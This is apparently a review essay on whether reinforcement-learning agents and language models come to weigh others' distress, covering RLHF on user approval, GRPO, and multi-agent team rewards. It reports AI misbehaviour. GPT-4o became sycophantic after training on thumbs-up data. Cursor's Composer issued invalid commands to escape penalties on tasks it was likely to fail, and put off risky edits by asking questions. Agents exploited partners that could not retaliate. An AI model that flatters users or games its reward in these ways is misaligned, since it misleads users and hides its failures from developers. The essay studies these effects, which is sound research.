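The result seems to be evidence against the idea that shared fate can produce concern. The episode ended for both agents when either starved, so the Partner's hunger predicted the end of the Possessor's own rewards. A Possessor that could see the hunger might have learned to prevent it.

Yoshida and Man explain the lack of sharing in the first task by pointing out that passing food always leaves the Possessor at risk of running low, while eating does not. This leaves open why the end of the episode was not a worse risk. The explanation that follows is an inference from their reward formula, not something they tested. If one adds up the rewards over an episode, leaving out discounting, nearly everything cancels:

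total = β(D₀ − D₁) + β(D₁ − D₂) + … = β × (first drive − last drive)

The Possessor gains reward by getting from hungry to well fed, and after that its gains and losses balance. In the grid task, drive is the square of the energy level and β is 100, so a Possessor that starts at −0.5 earns 100 × 0.25, or 25 points, by eating its way back to 0. If it then stays within 0.05 of that level, its later rewards can never total more than 0.25 points. The Partner's hunger predicted the end of the episode, but the Possessor loses almost no reward when an episode ends after 350 steps instead of 2,000.

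Discounting weakens the link further. These experiments set γ to 0.99, so a loss 300 steps away counts for about 5 percent of its full value. In the field task, either agent might later need rescuing, so each may have a stake in its partner, as animals that take turns helping each other do. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps.

If the Possessor also earned 1 point for every step it survived, as Bussmann's robot did, the common end would deprive it of future reward. With γ at 0.99, an endless future would be worth 100 points, but with a Partner 100 steps from starvation the future would be worth only 63. The Partner's hunger would then predict a loss of 37 points, and a Possessor that could see it would have a selfish reason to cross the corridor with food. Retraining the observing agents with this one change would show whether they learn to share.

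The earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man's *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), concluded that such agents need some motivation beyond keeping themselves healthy. If the calculation above is right, that conclusion holds for agents that lose little when their partner dies, and the experiments provide no evidence about agents that would lose a great deal.

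*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent whose episode continues even if its partner dies. The agent plans ahead with hand-written rules rather than learning, and scores each plan only by its own predicted internal state, which can include the partner's distress multiplied by a weight. In a one-step choice between eating and passing food, the agent switched to passing when the weight reached about 0.91. In a longer corridor task with a low rate of energy use, a weight of 0.25 was enough. When both agents used energy faster, no weight up to 1 saved the partner, because the agent could not deliver the food in time.

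When Sanyal cut the connection to the partner's distress, or fed in the wrong energy level, the helping stopped. He acknowledges that at a weight of zero the partner's state cannot affect the agent's score, so the failure to help follows from the design. The experiment's thresholds are more useful. As in the prisoner's dilemma, no single weight is enough to produce helping in every case, because the weight needed depends on how much the agent loses by helping and how much the partner gains.

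### Cooperation through mutual pressure

Agents can also learn to cooperate without a team reward or a weight on each other's state. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemma games in which each agent earned only its own points. Selfish learners in this game usually end up defecting against each other.

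Weis and colleagues changed the opponents so that each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs. Each program had its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, which depended on what had happened in the previous round. The agent did not know which opponent it faced, so it had to infer this from the opponent's moves and adjust its play during the game, which is called *in-context* learning. Trained this way, the learners came to cooperate with one another.

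The researchers traced the result in three steps. First, agents that trained only against the simple programs learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. Second, a new agent that trained against a frozen copy of such an adaptable player learned to extort it. The new agent played so that cooperating was the adaptable player's best reply, while keeping the larger share of the points for itself. Third, when two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training reinforced the change. With one of the two learning methods they tried, however, some pairs of extortioners later went back to defecting.

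Two changes to the full training regime eliminated cooperation. Agents ended up defecting if they met only other learners, or if they received a description of their opponent at the start of each game. An agent with this description no longer had to infer who its opponent was from the opponent's moves, which left the opponent no way to influence it. Learners can also become less cooperative when they discover which agents' losses are tied to their own.

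In this arrangement, signs of a partner's displeasure predict a loss because the partner will soon defect against an agent that takes too much. The same agents defected heavily against simple programs that did not punish defection. They had learned to take account of a partner's ability to retaliate, and would have given nothing to a partner that could suffer but not retaliate.

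## Training language models on users' approval and displeasure

A person who is unhappy with a chatbot can complain, press a thumbs-down button or stop using it. Whether this lowers the reward of the chatbot's language model depends on how developers train the model. A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Developers shape that policy first by training the model to predict text and later by scoring its answers.

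### Distress as text to predict

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its penalty depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log P(actual next token)

Suppose a story reads "She opened the letter and began to cry." If the model gave "cry" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave "cry" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Giving "laugh" a probability of 0.5 in a happier story would also lead to a penalty of 0.69. The penalty depends only on the probability the model gave the word that appears, so a likely word about distress is penalized less than an unlikely word about happiness.

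Pretraining therefore teaches a model to recognise distress and to predict how people respond to it in writing. Their responses are often comforting but sometimes cruel, and the model learns to produce either, depending on the context. The model resembles Yoshida and Man's agents that could see a partner's hunger but whose own welfare did not depend on it. Unlike those agents, it can offer comfort by imitating people, without any reward for relieving distress.

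OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a further step in which the model learns from ideal answers written by people or other models. This training can make kind replies much more common, but the model is still imitating text.

### Whose judgement is the reward

Developers then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues explain in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers have commonly trained a *preference model* to imitate people's choices between answers and used its score as the reward. Many now add other material, such as examples generated from a written set of principles, but human feedback is still central.

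The usual preference model gives each answer a score and predicts the rater's choice from the difference:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices.

The rater is often not the person in distress. A grieving user's message is part of the prompt, and the user's grief affects the reward only through what the rater thinks of the reply. In the 2026 paper *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, a simulated customer angrily asks what has happened to a food order. An automatic judge gives 0 on every measure to a reply that grants an unreasonable refund and 100 to one that firmly refuses, so training on those scores would teach the model to leave this customer angry.

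A user's rating of a chatbot's answer measures displeasure with the answer, which is only one kind of distress. A user who is furious with a colleague can still rate the answer highly because the chatbot took their side.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, made another party's mood the whole reward. Their team at the Chinese company Tencent used a second language model to play the user, giving it a personality, a backstory, an aim for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user works out how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends early if the score falls to 0. The reward is:

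reward = final emotion score ÷ 100

Training a language model on users' approval and displeasure uses a socially weighted reward with no term for the agent's own outcome. A low final score is the model's loss itself rather than a predictor of it. An unhappy message halfway through the conversation predicts that loss, so it works as a distress cue.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts). They compared two common training methods, PPO and GRPO, and in some runs made the model write out its reasoning before each reply. The table shows average final emotion scores on the Sentient Benchmark, a test that uses the same kind of simulated user.

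| Training | Replies directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | – |
| PPO | 61.7 | 79.2 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 72.0 |

The best method cut the share of conversations ending with a score below 10 from 76 to 9 percent. The model also improved in everyday chat, from 37.8 to 62.1, and lost little of its ability in mathematics.

By default, the same language model played the users in training and in the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what pleases that model. With stricter, more reserved simulated users, the best model averaged 59.6. Training on the stricter users produced a lower average of 44.7 on the same harder test. The researchers suggest that these users gave the model too little feedback to learn from.

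During training, praise and what the researchers call deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. They interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they note that the little advice the best model gave began to improve the user's mood instead of lowering it. But their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the user's view and telling stories about the supporter's own life, which a language model doesn't have. The reward is also the same whether the user's problem is smaller or the user only feels better about it, so a student with an overdue essay might finish the conversation at 100 without having written it.

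### Why a sad start costs nothing

In GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and training compares them with one another. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), which applies the method to a search tool, describes how it turns raw rewards into group-normalised "advantages". The usual formula is:

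advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts to talk to a mildly annoyed user and four to talk to a bereaved one:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, annoyed user | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Reward, bereaved user | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Advantage, either user | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

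The bereaved user's rewards are all 0.5 lower, but subtracting the average removes the difference. Training discourages only the attempts that relieved the user less than average. If every attempt ends at 0.1 because nothing the model tries can cheer the user up, all the advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the conversation. Foerster's counterfactual method likewise assigned a robot no blame for a breakdown behind a locked door. Distress that a clumsy reply causes still affects training, because it lowers the reward for some attempts and not others.

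Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a critic to predict the final reward from the conversation so far, then subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. After training on many conversations with sad openings and low rewards, the critic predicts a lower reward when a new conversation opens sadly. This is vicarious negative value in the strict sense, but it belongs to the critic, which developers don't need after training. Subtracting the prediction again cancels the sad opening's effect on the policy's training signal.

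*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem at Meta, where engineers trained models to play AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To find conversations that their model handled badly, the engineers picked those with the lowest average scores. This gave them four times too many romantic and role-playing conversations, because longer conversations scored lower whatever the reply. Instead, they chose conversations in which the scores of several possible replies differed most, because a uniformly low score told them little about what the model could do better.

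### Real users' approval

Meta's goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. The main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Meta also trained models to predict real users' behavior, such as whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

Nie and colleagues judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave many thumbs-ups at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions varied between kinds of conversation, so the predictor could do well by recognising a romantic role-play without judging the reply. It also relied too much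 on whether the user had seemed satisfied before the reply. GRPO would cancel much of this bias, since every attempt follows the same earlier messages, but the predictor would still be poor at telling good replies from bad ones.

The team eventually used two of the predictions, for continuing and for thumbs-ups, only to help select examples for the model to imitate. Training could go wrong even with the annotators' judgements if the team relied on them too heavily. In 70.7 percent of comparisons, a scoring model trained on conversations from the public product rated the twelfth version's reply above its predecessor's, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The team afterwards treated any preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

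OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Users who grew angrier might still have been pleased with the answers, so training could reduce their displeasure with the chatbot while adding to their distress.

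OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked helpful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user approval. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once approval has more than half the weight of the main signal.

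The model had done well in trials with a small number of users and in most of OpenAI's other tests. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier statement about the episode, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

Training on approval can also teach a model to avoid blame. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' reactions into rewards for Composer, a model that writes and edits code in the programming tool Cursor. The team at first discarded attempts containing an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it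 hadn't written. In both cases Composer acted as Ruth does when she gets away from Tomas's trouble instead of relieving it. The team corrected the reward each time.

### Complaints as lessons

According to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), only 1 to 3 percent of users give explicit feedback, such as by pressing a button, and these users often hold extreme opinions. Others reveal what they think in their next message. In a collection of 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, users showed dissatisfaction in about 12 percent and satisfaction in 5 percent.

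DRIFT pairs an answer that a user complained about with a new answer, which the model writes after seeing the complaint. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on these pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the new answer more likely relative to the old one. A 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of answer quality, rose from 37.7 to 46.6 percent.

A user's complaint marks an answer as bad, but the training formula doesn't include the user's feelings. A polite correction and a furious outburst each produce one training pair with the same weight.

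Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, extract more detail from a complaint. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers yes and adds a few words, and the user objects. The researchers show the objection to the same model and check how it changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

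advantage of a token = log P(token, having seen the complaint) − log P(token, without it)

If the probability of an unwanted word falls from 0.6 to 0.06 when the model sees a user's complaint, the word's advantage is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely even when the model sees no complaint. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five reported measures.

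Here displeasure works as information about a better answer. If a user wrote only "this is making me miserable", the message would change the policy to the extent that seeing it would have changed the model's answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method maximises the user's hidden reward under idealised assumptions about users and the model, including that users' replies reflect how good the answers were for them.

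### Pleased but no better off

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether the answers people like are good for them. In one experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight rounds. One version endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version judged themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. Across this experiment and two others with imagined conflicts, people rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more inclined to return for advice.

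Using those ratings as a reward would train the model to endorse users. The experiments had no neutral version, so they don't show whether endorsement made people worse than no advice would have, or criticism made them better. The friend or partner on the other side of the quarrel didn't rate the responses and would have no influence on the training.

The same is true of users who stay silent. If an answer annoys 300 people out of 1,000 but only people who like it press a button, the developer receives only thumbs-ups. Reading users' messages, as DRIFT does, covers more people, but more than four in five conversations in its data showed neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction. A language model also derived the criteria for dissatisfaction from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the few who press buttons influenced how everyone else's messages were interpreted.

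Sharma and colleagues found a similar gap in real use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or writing all of the user's romantic messages. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting beliefs. But in a sample of over 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

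Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, often with regret. For example, someone sent a message the chatbot had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users apparently showed displeasure at harm only when they had noticed it. However, these ratings can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer.

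The researchers also tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of harmful ones, so the preference model was less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but offered little protection.

Even a small bias in the scores can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that, to a first approximation, reinforcement learning from human feedback increases agreement with users if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the rest. In a common form of this training, a penalty of strength β discourages large changes to the policy. If every agreeing answer outscores every other answer by the same gap, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(gap ÷ β). With a gap of 0.5 and a β of 0.25, a model that agreed half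 the time would come to agree 88 percent of the time. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to prevent the increase.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests a possible source of such a bias. A person may mark an answer down because it is wrong or because it is uncomfortable to read, and a single score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A model that learns to avoid low scores therefore learns to avoid uncomfortable truths as well as errors.

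### When feedback could track welfare

Users' displeasure still has some value as a guide. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done and complain when it doesn't work. In their trial, a newly trained version of Composer received about 3 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and about 2 percent more of its edits stayed in users' code. The second figure matters because users don't keep faulty code just because the model flatters them.

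In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested when learning from users' reactions works. He had small language models do simulated jobs by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. He ran 127 simulations, some as long as a year. In the shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had got what they wanted. When the judge mistook polite resignation for approval, three of five models collapsed. When a better judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five stayed close to the performance of a model trained on the true outcomes for the first two weeks. By day 60 their performance had declined, apparently because clear verdicts were too scarce.

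In a customer-service task, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. People can hide displeasure out of politeness, or feel none because they don't yet know about the harm.

Feedback from users should therefore track their welfare best when they can see the result and say clearly what they think of it, and when developers hear from more than a few eager users. People who ask for programming help can often see the result within an hour. The results of advice about a marriage may take years to appear, so a rating given at the end of the chat comes far too early. A developer could ask the user again months later, or ask the spouse, but both would be slow and intrusive. Sharma and colleagues recommend preference training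 that takes long-term outcomes into account.

### After training stops

Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because it reads the earlier messages, but its trained disposition can change only if the developer trains it again. Even if users' displeasure no longer has any consequences, the disposition can't undergo extinction as Ruth's dread did, however many harmless complaints the model receives.

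Some developers update their models often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and Composer's team can release a new version every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code as people type, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step, which it called fast for the industry.

Software around a model can also learn from users' reactions while the model's weights stay fixed. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores a user's next message, penalizing signs of displeasure such as "incorrect" or "redo" with −1 and rewarding words such as "thanks" with up to +1. The scores update a profile of that user, which helps decide which of their stored preferences the model sees.

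Training leaves the released model with a changed policy. GRPO, direct preference optimization and Kleine Buening's method don't train the model to estimate how bad a user's distress is, so a model could learn to comfort people reliably without forming such an estimate. It might form one anyway, but its comforting replies alone would not show that it had.

A policy can also outlast its reward in a way that a learned value can't. Suppose a developer resumes training with GRPO but gives comforting and indifferent replies the same reward. Every advantage is 0, so the rewards don't push the model back towards indifference. Many versions of GRPO include a term that keeps the policy close to an earlier one, which would help preserve the habit if the earlier model already comforted people. The habit would weaken only if the new training rewarded conflicting behaviour, or changed the habit by accident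 while teaching the model something else.

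## Training language models on solitary tasks, in teams and against opponents

Developers also train language models on tasks whose reward doesn't depend on a user's opinion. The model solves a mathematics problem, plays a game or works on a project with copies of itself, and a program or another model scores the result. Another agent's trouble can leave the model's reward unchanged, like the stranger's trouble on Ruth's mountain, raise it, like the rival's, or lower it, like the roped partner's.

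### Answers that a program can check

Much current training uses what *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls automatically checkable signals, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works. If a student writes "I'll fail the course if I can't do this" above an algebra problem, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the student feels.

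If opening with a kind sentence doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, training doesn't push the model towards or away from kindness. Kindness would lower the model's reward only indirectly, for example if comforting words used up space it needed for the algebra. Otherwise the model tends to keep the manner it learned in earlier training.

### An opponent with the same weights

In zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three such games: noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. The winner receives 1, the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw. The aim was to improve reasoning without people having to write problems and answers. The average score of one model with 4 billion weights rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent across eight reasoning tests. When the same model was trained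 instead to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model, it reached 39.7 percent.

The opponent was the model itself. A single network played both sides, with an instruction telling it which side it was on, and learned from both results. Since moving first can be an advantage, the researchers compared each result with the usual result for that role:

advantage = reward − running average for this game and role

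If the first player's average reward is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4, a draw gives the first player's moves an advantage of −0.4 and the second player's moves an advantage of +0.4. Without these separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty trains of thought.

Within a game, signs of an opponent's trouble predict a win. A negotiator who reveals how badly it needs a deal gives the other side an advantage. Because the same weights play both roles, training should reward the network for exploiting an opponent's revealed need and for not revealing its own. The network could learn to treat need as an opportunity and to hide its own.

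A model may not apply this lesson outside the games. People who competed over puzzles felt less sorry for rivals who sat in gum, a mishap unrelated to the puzzles. But a model whose instructions always identify the game and the role can easily tell a poker opponent from an upset user. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested their models on reasoning and on seven unfamiliar games, neither of which measures how a model treats someone in distress.

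### Training the coach and freezing the players

In a team, one agent's failure can cause a loss for every agent, but developers disagree about how much of that loss each should receive. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, catalogued 84 works on this and related topics. Fifteen combined different rewards, ten gave the team a shared reward, and four rewarded agents individually. Most of the rest used no such reward or rewarded how a team organised its work.

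The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains only the leader. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), an orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and their weights do not change. The developers chose this arrangement to avoid the credit assignment problem and keep training stable. The orchestrator's reward is:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-tasks finished) + quality of the result

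The first term keeps the orchestrator from doing everything itself, and the second keeps it from starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training.

Early in training, the second term makes a sub-agent's failure bad in itself. If λ₂ is 0.2 and one of five sub-agents fails to finish, the orchestrator loses 0.04 even if the final answer is perfect. Once λ₂ reaches zero, the failure is no longer penalized directly. It still predicts a loss, but only because it can spoil the answer or delay the work.

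Delay matters because the developers limit the number of steps on the longest path through the work. If three sub-agents run at once and take 10, 12 and 40 steps, that stage counts as 40 steps plus the orchestrator's own. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to notice a struggling sub-agent, but not to keep using it. According to Zhang, K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents, so it may often be easier to start another one, just as the warehouse robot did better by fetching a spare than by repairing its partner.

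The link also runs in one direction, since the orchestrator learns from the sub-agents' failures but they don't learn from its failures or one another's. Moonshot kept this arrangement for the next version. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes it as freezing the players and training only the coach.

### Paying for a contribution

A second approach trains several agents but tries to reward each for its own part. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a pair of agents. The Thinker writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and the Solver reads it and gives the answer. To find out what the Thinker contributed, the researchers also have the Solver answer alone:

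Thinker's credit = reward with the Thinker − reward without it

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the four possible cases are:

| Solver with the Thinker's help | Solver alone | Thinker's shared reward | Thinker's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows show how the reward scheme changes the link between the Solver's failure and the Thinker's loss. Under a shared reward, the Thinker does equally badly whenever the Solver fails. Under counterfactual credit, the Thinker loses only if it misled a Solver that would otherwise have succeeded. It can also gain by helping the Solver succeed where the Solver alone would have failed. The method cannot assign counterfactual credit to the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

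In one comparison, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on the main mathematics test with counterfactual credit than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model fell from 57.5 to 45.0 percent on a set of competition problems.

The same researchers tried letting the agents grade themselves and each other. The grades determine each agent's share of the responsibility, which slightly adjusts its reward. An agent with a larger share than usual gets a little more than 1 when the answer is right and a little less than −1 when it is wrong. A low grade from a colleague therefore reduces an agent's reward after a success and its penalty after a failure. The grade measures how much the agent mattered to the result, so it would be a poor indicator of whether the colleague was content.

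Newer methods assign rewards more precisely. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a separate model judges each sub-agent's report, and its verdicts determine how the team's advantage is divided. The judge considers whether a report could be useful, not whether the main agent used it, so a sub-agent need not lose reward when the main agent ignores good work. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has one model play every member of a team and rewards it for sharing and requesting useful information. An agent could then benefit when a teammate lacks information, because supplying it earns a reward.

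Feng and colleagues keep a single reward for the whole team but compare each agent's results with that agent's own average. Suppose a team succeeds in 70 percent of its attempts and calls in a checker only when an attempt is going badly, so that only 30 percent of the checker's attempts succeed. The checker would look bad against the team's average however well it worked. When compared with its own average, it receives positive advantages when it saves an attempt and negative ones when it doesn't, so being called in to help a struggling agent doesn't in itself count against it.

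### One advantage for a whole organisation

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) dropped individual credit altogether in *Avalon-M1*. Their model, from the company General Reasoning, has 120 billion weights, and copies of it work together as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists. They share files and a message board, and each can read a full record of any other's work. The copies differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen.

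The model attempts each task 16 times. The researchers add up the agents' rewards in each attempt, compare the total with those of the other attempts, and apply the resulting advantage to every token the agents wrote. Suppose a team's code passes 60 tests when the average attempt passes 70. Training then discourages everything the team wrote, including the work of a specialist who finished a flawless component early. If that specialist had helped a stuck colleague and the code had passed 80 tests, training would have encouraged the whole attempt, including the offer of help. An idle agent also gets full credit when its team beats the average.

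This method links agents' outcomes more closely than the others described here. But a colleague's failure doesn't affect training if it happens in every attempt, just as a user's sad opening message doesn't. As with the warehouse robots, a colleague's trouble matters only if it affects the team's results, such as tests passed or money made.

Training lasted 200 steps and covered 147 kinds of task, from rebuilding software to betting on sport. A fifth of the attempts used a single agent, but about 90 percent of the tokens came from teams. Each attempt had a time limit so that agents would benefit from sharing the work. The limit rose from two hours to just over five.

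The agents became more helpful to one another. Among attempts with at least two specialists, the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent at the beginning of training to nearly 60 percent near the end. Late in training, a specialist working on American football bets could not find a colleague's forecasting model in the shared files, so it wrote to ask how the work was going and to offer help. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent.

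Longer attempts explain part of the increase in offers, since they give agents more time to make one. If a two-hour attempt has a 10 percent chance of containing an offer and the hourly rate stays the same, a five-hour attempt has about a 23 percent chance. That leaves most of the rise to 60 percent unexplained. The measure counts plans and offers, and an agent can offer help that nobody needs.

### The same agents with separate scores

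Zarov and colleagues then had versions of the model from different points in training play games in which each agent had its own interests. In the public goods game, players keep their tokens or give them to a common fund that benefits everyone. In the stag hunt, eight players each choose between a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens, and a stag, which yields more, but only if at least six players choose it. In a third game, two teams of four can keep their tokens, spend them on their own team or against the other team, or put them into a pool for all eight players.

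| Behavior | Earlier in training | Later | At or near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to the common fund, no punishment | 81% (step 100) | 31% (step 150) | 50–53% |
| Giving when players can punish one another | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Choosing the stag | 98% | Falling | 56% |
| Spending against the other team | 56% (step 50) | About 2% (steps 150–165) | 10–12% |

Without punishment, giving was about half at step 50, then rose, collapsed and partly recovered. At every stage of training, players began each game generously, but from step 150 onwards nobody gave anything in the last round of 71 percent of games, compared with 23 percent at step 100.

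Punishment makes giving worthwhile even for a player that cares only about its own tokens, so the steady 94 to 97 percent rate of giving is little evidence of concern for the others. Weis and colleagues' agents likewise cooperated with players that could retaliate and exploited the rest.

The stag hunt is different because each player does best when they all cooperate. A player may choose the hare because it doubts the others will cooperate, not because it is selfish. If it sees a 50% chance that five others will join it, the stag is the better bet only if it pays more than 8 tokens. The agents' reasoning fits this explanation. By step 150, nearly all of them mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, while openly self-interested language did not become more common. Their reasoning also grew from 700 words each to about 1,100. Groups caught the stag in an average of 2.97 of three rounds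 at first and 1.47 at the end.

The agents spent less against the other team because harming it gained them nothing, which does not show that they had come to care about it. They kept much of what they saved, raising the share of tokens they held from 20 percent to between 47 and 58 percent, and gave some of the rest to their own team. The pool that benefited everyone never received more than 1 percent.

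In another scenario, an underwater crew of eight had too little air, and two had to leave to save the other six. Agents volunteered at every stage of training. Unnecessary deaths, which happened when more than two left, fell from 0.73 to 0.20 per run, which suggests that the agents coordinated better rather than became less willing to leave. But in 2 of 30 runs at the end of training, most of the agents chosen by lot declined to leave, nobody took their place, and the whole crew ran out of air.

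### What the team reward taught

Sharing every gain and loss for 200 steps of training gave the agents little reason to treat one another's interests as their own. No agent had a gain of its own, so the reward never set one agent's gain against another's. The agents learned to help when helping raised the team's score, but the public goods game had no team score. A policy that had learned to pursue whatever score its instructions specified could therefore cooperate well in team training and poorly in the public goods game.

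This explanation fits the public goods game better than the stag hunt, where trusting the others would have raised each agent's own score. Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Cooperation held up when others enforced it or when the task itself rewarded it, and weakened when it depended on trust.

It isn't clear that the team reward caused the change. The researchers lacked the resources to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, so any long course of reinforcement learning might have produced the decline. For some tasks, such as trading, they also used a training formula chosen to make the agents more averse to risk, which might by itself lead them to prefer a certain hare to an uncertain stag in a stag hunt. A matched single-agent run and a team run without the risk-averse formula would separate these possibilities.

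Another test concerned people outside the team. The agents were engineers whose employer wanted them to sign a false safety report for a product that could start fires in customers' homes. At least 99 percent refused at every point in training, though the customers' safety had no effect on the rewards the model had trained on. Refusing to take part in harm seems to have survived from earlier training without any reward to maintain it. The share who also took the more demanding step of telling the regulator varied much more, falling from 68 percent to below 40, returning to 68, and ending at 53.

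### Cooperation before and after post-training

Other models also cooperate less after training that had nothing to do with teams. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models at three stages: after pretraining, after training to imitate good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

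The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see forty rounds. In each pair, the first figure is for the payoffs that most favour cooperation and the second for those that least favour it. In the donation game, a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. The assurance game resembles the stag hunt.

| Game | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
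|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60%, 57% | 43%, 34% | 42%, 31% |
| Donation | 54%, 54% | 16%, 13% | 12%, 9% |
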